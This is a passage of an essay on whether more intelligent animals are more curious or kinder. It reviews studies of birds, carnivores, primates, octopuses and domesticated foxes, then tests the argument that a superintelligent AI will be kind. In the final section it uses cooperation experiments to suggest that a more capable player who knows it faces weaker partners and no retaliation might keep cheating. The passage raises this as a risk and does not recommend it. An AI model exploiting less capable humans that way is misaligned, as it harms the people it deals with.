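Exploration without a reward is the best evidence of a drive to know. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked on a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers. They got no food for opening it, but they kept practicing until they could open it accurately, and they improved much as hungry monkeys do when working for food.

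Even then, a monkey might enjoy handling latches without wanting to know how they work. A stricter test offers information that the animal can't use. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall (2010) gave pigeons two options. One produced food 20% of the time, and a coloured light signalled straight away whether food was coming. The other produced food 50% of the time, but its lights didn't predict whether food was coming. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, even though it produced 60% less food.

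This may be curiosity, or the pigeons may have learned to like a light that always came before food. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) review experiments of this kind in *To know or not to know* and conclude that questions remain about the mechanisms behind such choices. If the pigeons are choosing out of curiosity, a bird doesn't need to be especially intelligent to be curious.

A wish to learn and a taste for novelty should also fade at different times. An animal that wants to learn should lose interest in random static sooner than in a pattern it is starting to master. Human infants look longest at sequences that let them learn fastest, and Ajuwon and colleagues suggest looking for the same tendency in animals.

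### Objects in the zoo

The comparison that best supports a link between curiosity and intelligence is a 1966 study in which Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges gave objects to zoo animals of more than 100 species and recorded how much each animal looked at and touched them. According to Improbable Research's *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)* (2015), the objects were pairs of wooden blocks, steel chains, wooden dowels and rubber tubes, and a crumpled ball of white paper. The researchers roughly matched the size of the objects to the size of the animal. None of the objects contained food, so the study tested exploration without a reward.

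Primates and carnivores investigated the most. Rodents and a mixed group of other mammals, including marsupials, investigated less, and reptiles hardly responded. This resembles Goertzel's ranking of reptiles, mammals and humans, except that carnivores investigated about as much as primates.

The objects suited some animals better than others. A monkey can pick up a chain and a bear can chew a dowel, but a snake can do little with either. Recording looks as well as touches only partly solves this problem, because many animals investigate mainly by smell. Reptiles also tend to move slowly, especially when cool, so a tortoise that needs half an hour to reach an object will seem indifferent in a short test.

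Captivity may have affected the ranking too. A bored animal has more reason to investigate a rubber tube, and some species probably suffer more from boredom than others. Sambrook and Buchanan-Smith thought the results were broadly related to each species' ecology. Hunters and fruit-eaters have to search for food that is sometimes hard to get at, while grazing animals have food all around them. That could explain why carnivores and primates both ranked high, even if general intelligence had no influence of its own.

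### Fear of the new in birds

Recent studies include many more animals, but most measure neophobia. Experimenters usually place familiar food beside a strange object, time how long the animal takes to touch the food, and subtract the time it takes when there is no object.

A bird that normally starts eating after 30 seconds, but takes 90 seconds when the object is beside the food, scores 60. It may have spent the extra minute keeping away in fear, or spent part of it examining the object. A bird that eats at once scores near zero, even if it takes no interest in the object. The score therefore measures caution around food reasonably well but curiosity poorly.

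*Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids* (Miller, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) used this method with 241 birds from ten species of the crow family. Species that use urban areas, live in family groups or form large flocks were less wary of the objects. Species that store large amounts of one food in particular seasons were also less wary than those that store a variety of food all year. Living on an island, hunting live animals and belonging to the crow genus *Corvus* made no clear difference. But ten species are few for testing seven possible explanations, and the analysis accounted for shared ancestry only by whether a species belonged to *Corvus*.

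Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) tested some of the same ideas in a much larger study, *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, which combined data on 1,439 birds of 136 species from 25 taxonomic orders. It was the first study of the ManyBirds Project, in which laboratories, zoos and field sites follow a common procedure. The researchers made objects a third to half the size of the bird, in four standard colours and with nothing that looked like an eye.

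Diet and migration were the clearest predictors after the team allowed for shared ancestry. The extra wait was about 62 seconds shorter for each additional type of food in a species' diet (95% interval 13 to 109), so a species that eats five types would wait about four minutes less than one that eats only one. Species that stay in one region waited about 136 seconds less than migrants, though this estimate is much less certain (6 to 275).

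Both results make ecological sense. A bird that eats almost anything often benefits from trying something new, while a migrant keeps arriving in places where it doesn't know what is dangerous. The city effect from the crow study did not reappear, so it may be specific to crows or may never have been real. About 90% of the birds lived in captivity, so the results may not hold in the wild.

The ManyBirds team did not examine brains. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (Audet, Couture and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study of 203 birds from 15 species of perching bird, found no link between neophobia and brain size, with or without adjustment for body size. The more neophobic species also did no better or worse on any of the cognitive tests. Fifteen species are too few to rule out a weak link, but nothing in these three studies suggests that clever birds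 are bolder.

Avoiding new things and wanting to explore them also seem to be separate motives. Claudia Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues (2002) tested 61 parrot species for both. They placed food beside a new object to test avoidance, and timed how soon the birds touched an object to test exploration. According to the corvid study, insect-eating parrots were more neophobic than plant-eaters, perhaps because some insects are poisonous. Exploration depended on more factors, including habitat and whether the species lived on islands.

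*Street smart*, a study of wild birds and human litter, suggests that crows quickly learn to sort new things into safe and unsafe. This may help explain how they can be both wary and inventive. A crow could stay well away from a strange object until it has decided that the object is harmless, then take it apart.

### Innovation and brain size

The evidence for a link with cognition is much better when researchers count innovations. Louis Lefebvre and colleagues collected published reports of birds using new foods or new feeding methods. As *Behavioral flexibility* describes, they found more reports for groups of birds whose forebrains are large for their body size, first across 17 orders in North America and the British Isles and later in Australasia. Daniel Sol, Lefebvre and colleagues (2005) then examined more than 600 releases of birds outside their native range and found that species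 with relatively large brains were more likely to establish themselves.

An innovation count depends on how often an animal tries something new and how often the attempt works. Suppose one species tries ten new actions a day and 1% succeed, while another tries two and 5% succeed. Both average one innovation every ten days, although the first tries five times as often. So a high count could come from a strong urge to explore, from skill, or from both.

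Counts also depend on what observers choose to report, as records of deception do. A birdwatcher may write to a journal about a clever crow but ignore a sparrow that does the same thing, and adjusting for the number of papers on each species can't correct for that.

Audet and colleagues checked the counts against experiments. They gave each bird four tasks in which it had to remove an obstacle to reach food, for example by pulling, flipping or piercing something. Species with more reports of new feeding techniques in the wild solved the tasks in fewer trials, so the reports reflect more than the habits of birdwatchers. Species with larger brains also needed fewer trials.

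But the same experiments suggest that innovation counts capture a fairly specific skill, finding new movements. Reports of birds eating new kinds of food did not predict success, and brain size did not predict how well a species learned which colour meant food, relearned the rule after it reversed, or resisted pecking at food behind a transparent barrier.

Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) found a similar link among carnivores. They put food in steel mesh boxes scaled to each animal's size and gave them to 140 zoo animals from 39 species. To open the box, an animal had to work out how to release the door, and 49 succeeded. The table covers the families with at least five animals. A relative brain size of 0 means the brain is as large as expected for a carnivore of that body weight.

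| Family | Animals tested | Opened the box | Average relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears | 13 | 69% | 0.20 |
| Raccoons and relatives | 13 | 54% | 0.08 |
| Weasels, otters and relatives | 17 | 47% | −0.01 |
| Cats | 52 | 29% | −0.09 |
| Hyenas | 7 | 29% | −0.19 |
| Dogs and relatives | 25 | 24% | 0.19 |
| Mongooses, including meerkats | 5 | 0% | −0.42 |

The dog family did poorly, even though their brains are about as large relative to body size as those of bears. But across the 39 species, larger relative brain size predicted success after the researchers accounted for shared ancestry (p = 0.013). Species that live in larger groups did not do better.

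The boxes contained food, so the animals had a reason to open them without being curious. How quickly an animal approached the box did not predict whether it would succeed. Persistence may have mattered, since in an analysis limited to species with at least three animals, those that worked longer were more likely to succeed. *In what sense are dogs special* reports that Alex Thornton and Jamie Samson found wild meerkats good at such problems and also suspected that persistence, rather than cognitive ability, explained their success.

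Exploration helps some animals solve problems. In *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving*, eight of 35 wild raccoons learned to open a puzzle box, and those that tried a wider range of actions on their first visit were more likely to succeed. Among the carnivores Benson-Amram tested, the range of actions had no clear effect on success. Wider exploration may therefore help explain differences between individual raccoons without explaining differences between species, such as why bears outperform mongooses.

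Primates offer less independent evidence than it might seem, because Reader and colleagues' intelligence score for them already includes innovation.

### Orangutans in the forest and in captivity

Orangutans are more curious in zoos than in the wild, which suggests that curiosity does not come directly from a species' intelligence. Sofia Forss, Carel van Schaik and colleagues (2015) placed the same kinds of unfamiliar items in the forest canopy and in zoo enclosures. The wild orangutans mostly looked from a distance and left the items alone, while the zoo orangutans readily approached and handled them.

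Van Schaik and colleagues (2016) call the orangutan a "reluctant innovator". In the forest, an unfamiliar fruit may be poisonous, and an ape that spends most of its time alone can't watch a companion try it first. Young orangutans learn what is safe from their mothers and have little need to experiment. Zoo orangutans have few dangers to avoid and plenty of spare time, and they see people handle new things every day.

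Experience in captivity also matters. Wild and captive orangutans belong to the same species, so the difference in their behaviour is unlikely to come from a difference in inherited intelligence. Laura Damerius and colleagues (2017) tested about a hundred orangutans in zoos and rescue centres and found that those most interested in an unfamiliar human solved problems best. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* notes, in reviewing earlier work, that more curious orangutans are also more likely to learn to solve a problem. Good problem-solvers may simply be more confident with new things.

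*Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* reports that the effect isn't limited to apes. This is a problem for the zoo ranking because captivity may raise curiosity more in some species than in others. Suppose orangutans touched new objects in 5% of trials in the wild and 80% in a zoo, while another species went from 20% to 40%. Orangutans would rank first in the zoo but second in the wild. Tests on captive animals can show how curious a species is capable of being when it is safe, but not how curious it usually is.

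### The octopus

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Large brains therefore evolved separately in the two lineages. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms. A sea slug, which is also a mollusc, has about 20,000.

The octopus's way of life has almost none of the features biologists use to explain kindness in mammals and birds. Most octopuses live alone, and many species live only a year or two. A female guards her eggs for weeks, cleaning them and supplying them with fresh water while eating little or nothing, but she dies around the time they hatch. In the common octopus, the hatchlings drift away in the plankton, and no parent feeds, protects or teaches them.

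Octopuses explore objects that they can't eat. Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson (1999) gave eight giant Pacific octopuses a floating pill bottle. Most examined it and lost interest. Two repeatedly pushed it away with jets of water, and the tank's current carried it back to them. Mather and Anderson compared this with bouncing a ball.

Michael Kuba, Ruth Byrne and colleagues (2006) followed this up by giving 14 common octopuses Lego objects and food on seven consecutive days. Nine showed play-like behaviour, such as repeatedly pushing and pulling the Lego or towing it around the tank. Making the animals hungrier had no significant effect on this behaviour. It appeared mostly between the third and sixth days, after the octopuses had had time to examine the objects, so they were probably no longer checking whether the Lego was food.

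The samples are small, and an octopus in a bare tank has little else to do. Calling the behaviour play is also an interpretation, so the researchers call it "play-like". Still, curiosity can probably evolve without parental care after hatching, group life or even a long life. It may be especially useful to an octopus, which has to learn about many kinds of prey and danger on its own.

Octopuses show little sign of concern for others, so they don't challenge the view that such concern comes from care and group life. Many octopuses eat smaller members of their own species. Some hunt alongside fish, which is cooperation in the broad sense because both may catch more, but Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues (2020) filmed octopuses punching their fish partners, sometimes with no obvious gain in food. Nobody has given octopuses anything like the group service test, and unasked giving would probably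 be hard to test fairly in an animal that avoids company.

### Interest without goodwill

The evidence that curiosity goes with intelligence is somewhat stronger than the evidence that kindness does. In both songbirds and carnivores, species with larger brains are better at finding new solutions, and exploring is one way to find them. Among primates, by contrast, brain size explained very little about giving. But the bird and carnivore studies mainly measured what animals can do when food is available. The broadest comparison of animals' desire to know is still the 1966 zoo experiment, despite its difficulties.

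Curiosity may also contribute to intelligence. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* reports that infants whose attention responded more to new information had higher IQ scores about three years later. Perhaps curious infants learn more, or perhaps noticing when there is something to learn is itself a sign of intelligence. But these differences are within one species, so they don't show whether more intelligent species are more curious.

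Curiosity about other animals doesn't make an animal kind to them. The kea, a New Zealand parrot, is famous for investigating and dismantling objects, including parts of cars. After settlers brought sheep to the mountains in the nineteenth century, some keas learned to land on the backs of living sheep, peck through the wool and eat their fat.

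## Why large brains and social motives sometimes evolve together

Elephants comfort distressed companions, and humans, who have the largest brains of any primate, share food with strangers. Comparisons so far haven't shown that large brains and kind motives go together as a general rule, but they do so often enough to need explaining. The four main explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Which change came first | What else we should find |
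|---|---|---|
| Intelligence produces kind motives | Larger brains | Cleverer species are kinder even when their family and group lives are alike |
| Cooperation selects for intelligence | Cooperation | Brains grow most where animals must keep track of who helps and who cheats |
| Something else, such as long parental care, favours both | The other factor | The link disappears among species with equal amounts of that factor |
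| A few lineages inherited both | Either, for unrelated reasons | The link depends on a handful of branches and is absent within them |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and different ones could apply to different animals. The evidence so far counts against the idea that intelligence produces kind motives. Brain size predicted giving in primates far less well than shared care of young did, and octopuses, which are intelligent but solitary, show little sign of concern for others.

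### Whether social life made brains larger

A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its oxygen, so natural selection would favour such a brain only if it brought a large benefit. According to the *social brain hypothesis*, large brains benefit primates mainly by helping them manage relationships. A monkey has to remember its allies, its rivals and their dealings with each other. The number of pairs grows faster than the group does, from 10 in a group of 5 to 1,225 in a group of 50.

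The anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported in 1992 that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. He extended the trend to humans and estimated a natural group size of about 150, now known as Dunbar's number. But group size is a poor measure of kindness, since an animal in a large group has more rivals to watch as well as more friends. Even if the demands of social life did lead to larger brains, that would link brain size only indirectly to concern for others.

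DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) challenged the social brain hypothesis in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, using a much larger sample of species. After allowing for body size and ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that several measures of social life did not predict brain size. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien explains that fruit grows in scattered places, ripens at different times and often has a protective skin, so finding and eating it may take more thought. Fruit also supplies more energy for a large brain. DeCasien had noticed that two earlier studies were both presented as support for the hypothesis, although one found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other found them in species where both sexes have several mates.

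The same year, in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, Powell, Isler and Barton ran the same analysis on two datasets on primate behaviour, using the same brain measurements for both. Body weight alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 73% in the other. Adding group size, diet, home range, activity by day or night, and life on the ground or in trees raised these figures only to 80% and 75%.

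Home range was the most consistent predictor, and group size made little difference. But the other predictors differed between the two collections, even when the species were identical. When Powell and colleagues limited the analysis to the species in an older, widely used set of brain measurements, group size became important again.

Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, modelled whole-brain and neocortex size in 40 primate species using all 63 combinations of six possible predictors. The number of females in a group was a significant predictor of whole-brain size in only 4 of the 32 models that included it, but of neocortex size in all 32. The share of fruit in the diet was significant in 26 of its 32 whole-brain models and in none of its neocortex models.

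Wartel and colleagues could also reverse both of DeCasien's main results. Diet stopped being significant when they pooled more data on the predictors, and group size became significant when they used different brain measurements. Their new estimate of Dunbar's number was 22 people, with a 95% interval from far less than one to about 310 million.

Defenders of the social brain hypothesis see a pattern in these disagreements. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and concluded that social life correlates with absolute brain size and with the neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, argues that primates evolved larger brains as they came to rely on large groups for protection from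 predators, but that this was possible only for species that ate more fruit.

Large brains plausibly evolved through a combination of causes. *Why big brains*, a comparison of primates and carnivores, found that primate brain size was linked to diet and to two measures of social life. In carnivores, its evidence pointed to ecology instead. But a few dozen primate species are too few to show how much each cause contributed when so many possible causes overlap.

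### Evolving clever players in a computer

A simulation avoids some of these problems because the researchers know exactly what selection favours. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated populations of 50 individuals that played repeated games against one another. Each individual had a small neural network that took in the two players' scores from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next.

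A network could have up to ten nodes for calculation and ten more for remembering earlier rounds. The researchers measured intelligence by the total number of nodes. An individual with no nodes either always cooperated or always cheated. Individuals with higher average scores had more offspring, but each node reduced their chance of reproducing. Offspring inherited their parent's network with random changes, which could add or remove nodes. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each of two games, and each run lasted 50,000 generations.

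| What the players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| Both cheat | 2 each | 1 each |
| One cheats | 7 for the cheat, 1 for the cooperator | 8 for the cheat, 2 for the cooperator |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game used earlier to test Chaubard's golden rule, players score more by cheating unless they are likely to meet again. The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each of whom would like the other to shovel. In this game, a player whose partner cheats scores 2 points by cooperating and 1 by cheating. If players met only once, they would end up cooperating about a quarter of the time.

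Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected if individuals met only once, because an individual then gained by working out whom to cooperate with. Some networks evolved to retaliate against cheats or to forgive a single offence. Others stopped cooperating with opponents that always cheated, and some cooperated at first in order to cheat later. As strategies became more complex, selection favoured still larger networks that could outwit them.

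Cooperation therefore selected for intelligence, but only temporarily. Once most of the population cooperated, simple individuals that always cooperated could spread, and cheats then exploited them. The populations went through this cycle repeatedly.

Greater intelligence did not make the populations more cooperative overall. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average (rank correlation −0.23). In the snowdrift game, there was practically no correlation (0.009). The more intelligent populations varied more, reaching both higher and lower levels of cooperation. This counts against Chaubard's idea that sufficiently intelligent players would discover the golden rule and keep to it.

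The results may also help explain why both ants and humans are among the most cooperative species. McNally and colleagues suggest that close relatives can evolve to help each other unconditionally, which takes little intelligence. Animals that cooperate with non-relatives have to be choosier about whom they help and when.

Individuals in the simulation could not choose their partners, learn about others' reputations or favour their relatives. They had no food to find and no young to raise, and each population played only one game. The number of nodes measures how complicated an individual's behaviour could be, not how well it reasoned. The networks had no motives beyond a tendency to cooperate or cheat, so the simulation can't distinguish helping out of concern from helping for a later reward. It shows that cooperation could have driven the growth of intelligence, but not that it did in any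 real animal.

### Feeding a growing brain

A young animal needs energy to build its brain long before that brain is good at finding food. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "bootstrapping problem". It is severe in humans, since a child's brain at its peak demand uses about two-thirds of the body's resting energy use, as Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) estimated. The solution is for someone else to supply the energy, through large eggs, pregnancy, milk, food or warmth.

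Birds provide a good test because species differ in how long parents feed their young. Ducklings hatch with well-developed brains and soon find their own food. Young parrots and crows hatch helpless, and their parents feed them until their brains are fully grown. Species whose chicks hatch helpless have larger adult brains for their body size.

Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues (2021), in *Parental provisioning drives brain size in birds*, compared 1,176 bird species. Egg size, how developed the chicks were at hatching, and how long the parents fed them strongly predicted adult brain size. Adding measures of social life and ecology improved the predictions only slightly. Group size and the duration of social bonds, which are central to the social brain hypothesis, had almost no association with brain size once the researchers accounted for parental care.

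Drobniak told Jagiellonian University that bird brains began to change in size only after parental care had changed. That order supports the idea that changes in care led to changes in brain size. But van Schaik and colleagues warn that the influence probably runs in both directions, since parents with larger brains may be better at finding food and protecting a nest. Most of the usual statistical methods assume that it runs in only one.

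Parental care could also favour kind motives, because parents of helpless young evolve a strong response to signs of need. Selection for more feeding can strengthen that response, and the extra food can supply the energy a larger brain needs. Suppose the amount of care correlates at 0.6 with both brain size and kindness across many species, and nothing else connects brain size to kindness. The two would then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, although neither affects the other. Among species with equal amounts of care, the correlation would be zero.

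A mother can supply the energy her young need to grow large brains without having a caring motive, though. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, found that species with larger newborns have larger brains among birds, mammals, and sharks and their relatives. Warmer bodies also went with larger brains. Sharks and their relatives have brains about as large for their body size as those of birds whose chicks feed themselves, and in nearly half of the sampled species, the mother nourishes the embryos beyond the egg yolk. But sharks don't look after their young after birth.

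Brain size may depend mostly on how much energy the young receive, and generosity on how many animals provide it. A chimpanzee mother feeds and protects her infant for years, mostly alone, while marmosets, which have smaller brains but are more generous, share the work. In birds, brain size is not linked to the number of carers, which fits this idea. In mammals, however, species with more help from fathers and other carers tend to have larger brains. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to analyze brain size, total energy provided to the young, shared care and generosity together.

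### How many separate cases there are

Brains that are large relative to those of related animals evolved separately in at least six lineages: great apes, toothed whales, elephants, parrots, the crow family, and octopuses and their relatives. The number depends on what counts as large. Reader and colleagues inferred at least four separate increases in intelligence among primates alone. Counting whole vertebrate classes with large brains gives three.

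In five of the six lineages, all except the octopus, parents feed their young after birth or hatching, and most species live in groups for at least part of their lives. Even if we found kindness in all five and none in the octopus, we couldn't tell whether intelligence, parental care or group life was responsible.

Six cases are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. To calculate a 95% confidence interval using Ronald Fisher's method, we convert the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* independent cases. We then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the results back to correlations.

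For a correlation of 0.5, *z* is 0.549. With 100 independent cases, its standard error is 0.102, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. With 5 cases, the standard error is 0.707, and the interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.96. With 6 cases, the interval runs from about −0.52 to 0.93. The approximation is rough for such small numbers, but with so few cases the real relationship could be strongly positive, absent or negative. The interval around a correlation of 0.5 excludes zero only with 16 or more independent cases.

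Even a very large sample of species may contain few independent cases, because related species tend to resemble each other. Song and colleagues analysed brain size in 1,059 vertebrate species and estimated lambda, which measures this resemblance, at 0.995 out of a possible 1.

Shared descent also affects social motives. All mammals have a brain region called the medial preoptic area, at or near the front of the hypothalamus. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues destroyed one type of cell there in mice and found that both males and females became much worse parents. When they activated these cells in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them.

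Kazutaka Shinozuka, Kumi Kuroda and colleagues (2022) damaged part of the same region in marmoset monkeys that were helping to raise infants. The marmosets carried the infants less and were less tolerant of them, but their other social behaviour did not noticeably change. The researchers concluded that mammals have kept much the same mechanisms for parenting since their common ancestor.

Elephants, whales and apes probably inherited the basis of their tenderness towards their young from the same small-brained ancestor, long before their own brains grew large. If so, that tenderness is not three separate results of high intelligence. A mouse can care for its pups with a brain that weighs about half a gram. Intelligence might still influence how mammals extend that care to others, and shared inheritance can't by itself explain why related species differ, as prairie voles and meadow voles do.

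### Breeding for tameness

Through domestication, people can select for a social motive directly. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for friendliness towards people. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut offered food to young foxes while trying to stroke them, and let only the tamest breed. They limited the foxes' contact with people so that training could not explain the results.

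Trut (1999) described foxes bred without selection for intelligence. After ten generations, 18% of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. After twenty generations, the figure was 35%.

Erin Hecht and colleagues (2021) scanned 30 fox brains and found that the tame foxes had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes. So did a third line, which the Siberian team had bred to be aggressive. Selection increased grey matter in both lines, so the increase can't explain why one became friendly and the other hostile.

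Changing a motive can also make animals look cleverer. Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) found that tame fox cubs followed human pointing to hidden food as well as dog puppies did, and better than ordinary fox cubs. The tame cubs may simply have been less afraid of people and more interested in them. Burkart and colleagues make a similar point about cooperative breeders, whose tolerance may help them do well on social tasks even if their underlying ability is no greater. Some of the link between intelligence and kindness could therefore arise because friendly animals do better on some tests of intelligence.

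Dogs have brains roughly a quarter smaller than those of wolves of similar weight. They are much friendlier to people, but not more cooperative with each other. Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017) gave pairs of animals a tray of food that moved only if both pulled a rope at the same time. Most wolf pairs succeeded at least once, but almost no dog pairs did. In a later experiment by the same research group, wolves used a touchscreen to give food to members of their pack, while dogs living in packs did not.

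Wolves hunt together and help feed one another's pups. Free-ranging dogs mostly scavenge, and mothers usually get little help. This fits the view that shared care and mutual dependence produce helpful motives. But wolves also have larger brains than dogs, so the same evidence also fits the view that intelligence makes animals cooperative.

Researchers also disagree about what else changes when animals become tame. Some of Belyaev's foxes developed floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, which are common in domestic animals. Biologists call this set of traits the *domestication syndrome*. Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed in 2014 that the traits occur together because they all depend on the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo. These cells help form the adrenal glands, which affect fear and stress, as well as pigment cells and parts of the face and ears.

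Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2020) pointed out that Belyaev's foxes came from stock that Canadian fur farmers had bred since the late nineteenth century. Some of those foxes were already friendly or had white patches before the experiment began. They also argued that few domestic species have the whole set of traits. Trut and her colleagues replied that the friendliness and other changes in their foxes went well beyond anything in the Canadian stock.

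Some biologists think selection against aggression made bonobos milder than chimpanzees and also gave them smaller teeth and more juvenile skulls. If the domestication syndrome isn't real, those physical traits are poor evidence of such selection. The fox experiment would still show that breeders can make animals much friendlier to people within a few decades by selecting for friendliness itself.

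## What the inference from animals to AI requires

Belyaev's foxes became friendly because he bred them for friendliness, and he made no attempt to make them cleverer. People who expect kindness from a superintelligent machine are counting on intelligence itself to produce it, and they cite animals as evidence. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. More intelligent animal species tend to show more concern for others.
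2. Their intelligence causes that concern.
3. The same cause operates in AI systems.
4. The effect continues at levels of intelligence far above any animal's.
5. The resulting concern extends to humans.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones above it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance that AI will be kind could be higher, because developers might make it kind by other means.

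### Correlation and cause

The evidence that intelligence correlates with concern for others is weak. Brain size explained little of the variation in giving among primates, and simple forms of empathy occur even in zebrafish and voles. Perspective-taking does seem to increase with intelligence, but an animal can use that ability to help or to cheat. The evidence that intelligence causes concern is weaker still. Shared care of the young predicts unasked giving much better than brain size does, and long parental care may favour both large brains and kind motives without one causing the other.

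An experiment that changed only intelligence would test cause better than any comparison of species. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) came close by breeding guppies for large or small brains. After two generations, brain size relative to body size differed by about 9% between the two lines, and large-brained females did better in a numerical learning test. In 2014 the team reported that the large-brained fish also explored an unfamiliar tank more and released less stress hormone when confined, but were slower to eat from a new food source.

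This is some evidence that larger brains can lead to more exploration, although breeding for brain size may also have changed how fearful the fish were. A similar experiment on concern for others would need a species that helps others unasked, such as marmosets, and breeding them for brain size would take decades.

### Differences between people

Chaubard supports his forecast partly by saying that more intelligent people are more altruistic. But a pattern across species need not hold among the members of one species. Large mammal species generally live longer than small ones, but among dogs the pattern reverses, and Great Danes usually die years before terriers. Larger species tend to grow more slowly and lose fewer animals to predators, whereas large dogs grow unusually fast and seem to age sooner.

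The same could be true of intelligence, which might accompany parental care across species but good health or schooling among people. Evidence about people therefore can't confirm or refute a trend across species, but it can test the broader claim that intelligence brings concern for others wherever it increases.

Jeromy Anglim and colleagues (2022) combined studies of personality and intelligence covering more than 160,000 people. Of the five broad traits psychologists usually measure, openness to experience, which includes intellectual curiosity, had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at 0.20. The next strongest was −0.09, for neuroticism. Agreeableness, which includes sympathy and consideration, had a weaker correlation than either. More intelligent people therefore describe themselves as slightly more curious on average, but hardly more sympathetic.

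Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) compared the intelligence scores of about 700,000 Swedish men, tested for military service, with their convictions for violent crime. Men with higher scores had fewer convictions, with a standardised association of −0.19. Between full brothers the association was −0.10, which suggests that part of the link comes from things brothers share, such as their upbringing. Intelligence may well explain some of the rest, but not necessarily through greater concern for victims. An intelligent man may find a well-paid job, foresee the punishment or avoid being caught.

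Experiments with money show more clearly why intelligent people cooperate. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students a reasoning test and invited them back two days later to play games. The researchers put high and low scorers in separate sessions without telling them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing with the same partner. When it ended, the players got new partners.

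High and low scorers began by cooperating about equally often. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90% among high scorers and stayed at about 40% among low scorers. Much of the gap arose because low scorers were more likely to cheat after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but lost them their partner's cooperation later. High scorers were, if anything, quicker to punish a partner who cheated.

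Nothing suggests that the high scorers were more generous. When the researchers later asked players whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, high and low scorers gave similar answers. The two groups also differed little in a game where nobody could gain by abandoning a cooperative partner.

Proto and colleagues then cut the chance of another round from 75% to 50%. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one of the four high-scoring sessions. Against a partner who cooperates until cheated and never afterwards, a player with a 75% chance of another round can expect 192 points from always cooperating and 125 from cheating from the start. With a 50% chance, the totals are 96 and 75, so cooperating still earns more, but by a much smaller margin. If concern for the partner had been the main reason for cooperating, shortening the games should have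 mattered less.

None of these players knew how intelligent their partners were. A later experiment is closer to the situation of a superintelligent AI, which would know that the humans it dealt with were less capable. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used the same prisoner's dilemma but showed some players their own test score and their partner's approximate score. Seeing the scores reduced the higher scorer's odds of starting with cooperation by more than 75%. A player who would otherwise have started with cooperation 60% of the time would do so at most about 27% of the time.

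The higher scorers eventually learned that cheating didn't benefit them and went back to cooperating, but their partners lost the most in the meantime. These partners were fellow students who could retaliate. A player with nothing to fear from retaliation might never have had a reason to stop cheating.

The same researchers also tested a game in which both players want to coordinate, but each prefers a different outcome. When each player's preferred outcome was worth 48 points to them and 25 to the other player, higher scorers who knew they were ahead pushed for the outcome they preferred. When the payoffs were 48 and 12, they gave way more often. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the difference in scores may have helped the players settle who should give way when agreement was hard to reach, so giving way may not have been a sign of generosity.

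### Whether AI belongs on the same scale

Even if intelligence did cause concern for others in animals, the argument would also require AI to be intelligent in the same sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that minds can be placed on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. They argue that any way of weighting the many possible goals and environments to get one score is arbitrary.

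Anyone who wants to extend a trend in animals to a language model must first decide how intelligent the model is compared with the animals, which depends on how they weight different tasks. Suppose a model scores 95 on written tasks and 20 on physical ones, while a chimpanzee scores 5 and 80. If both kinds of task count equally, the model averages 57.5 and the chimpanzee 42.5. If physical tasks count three times as much, the model averages about 39 and the chimpanzee about 61, and neither weighting is obviously right.

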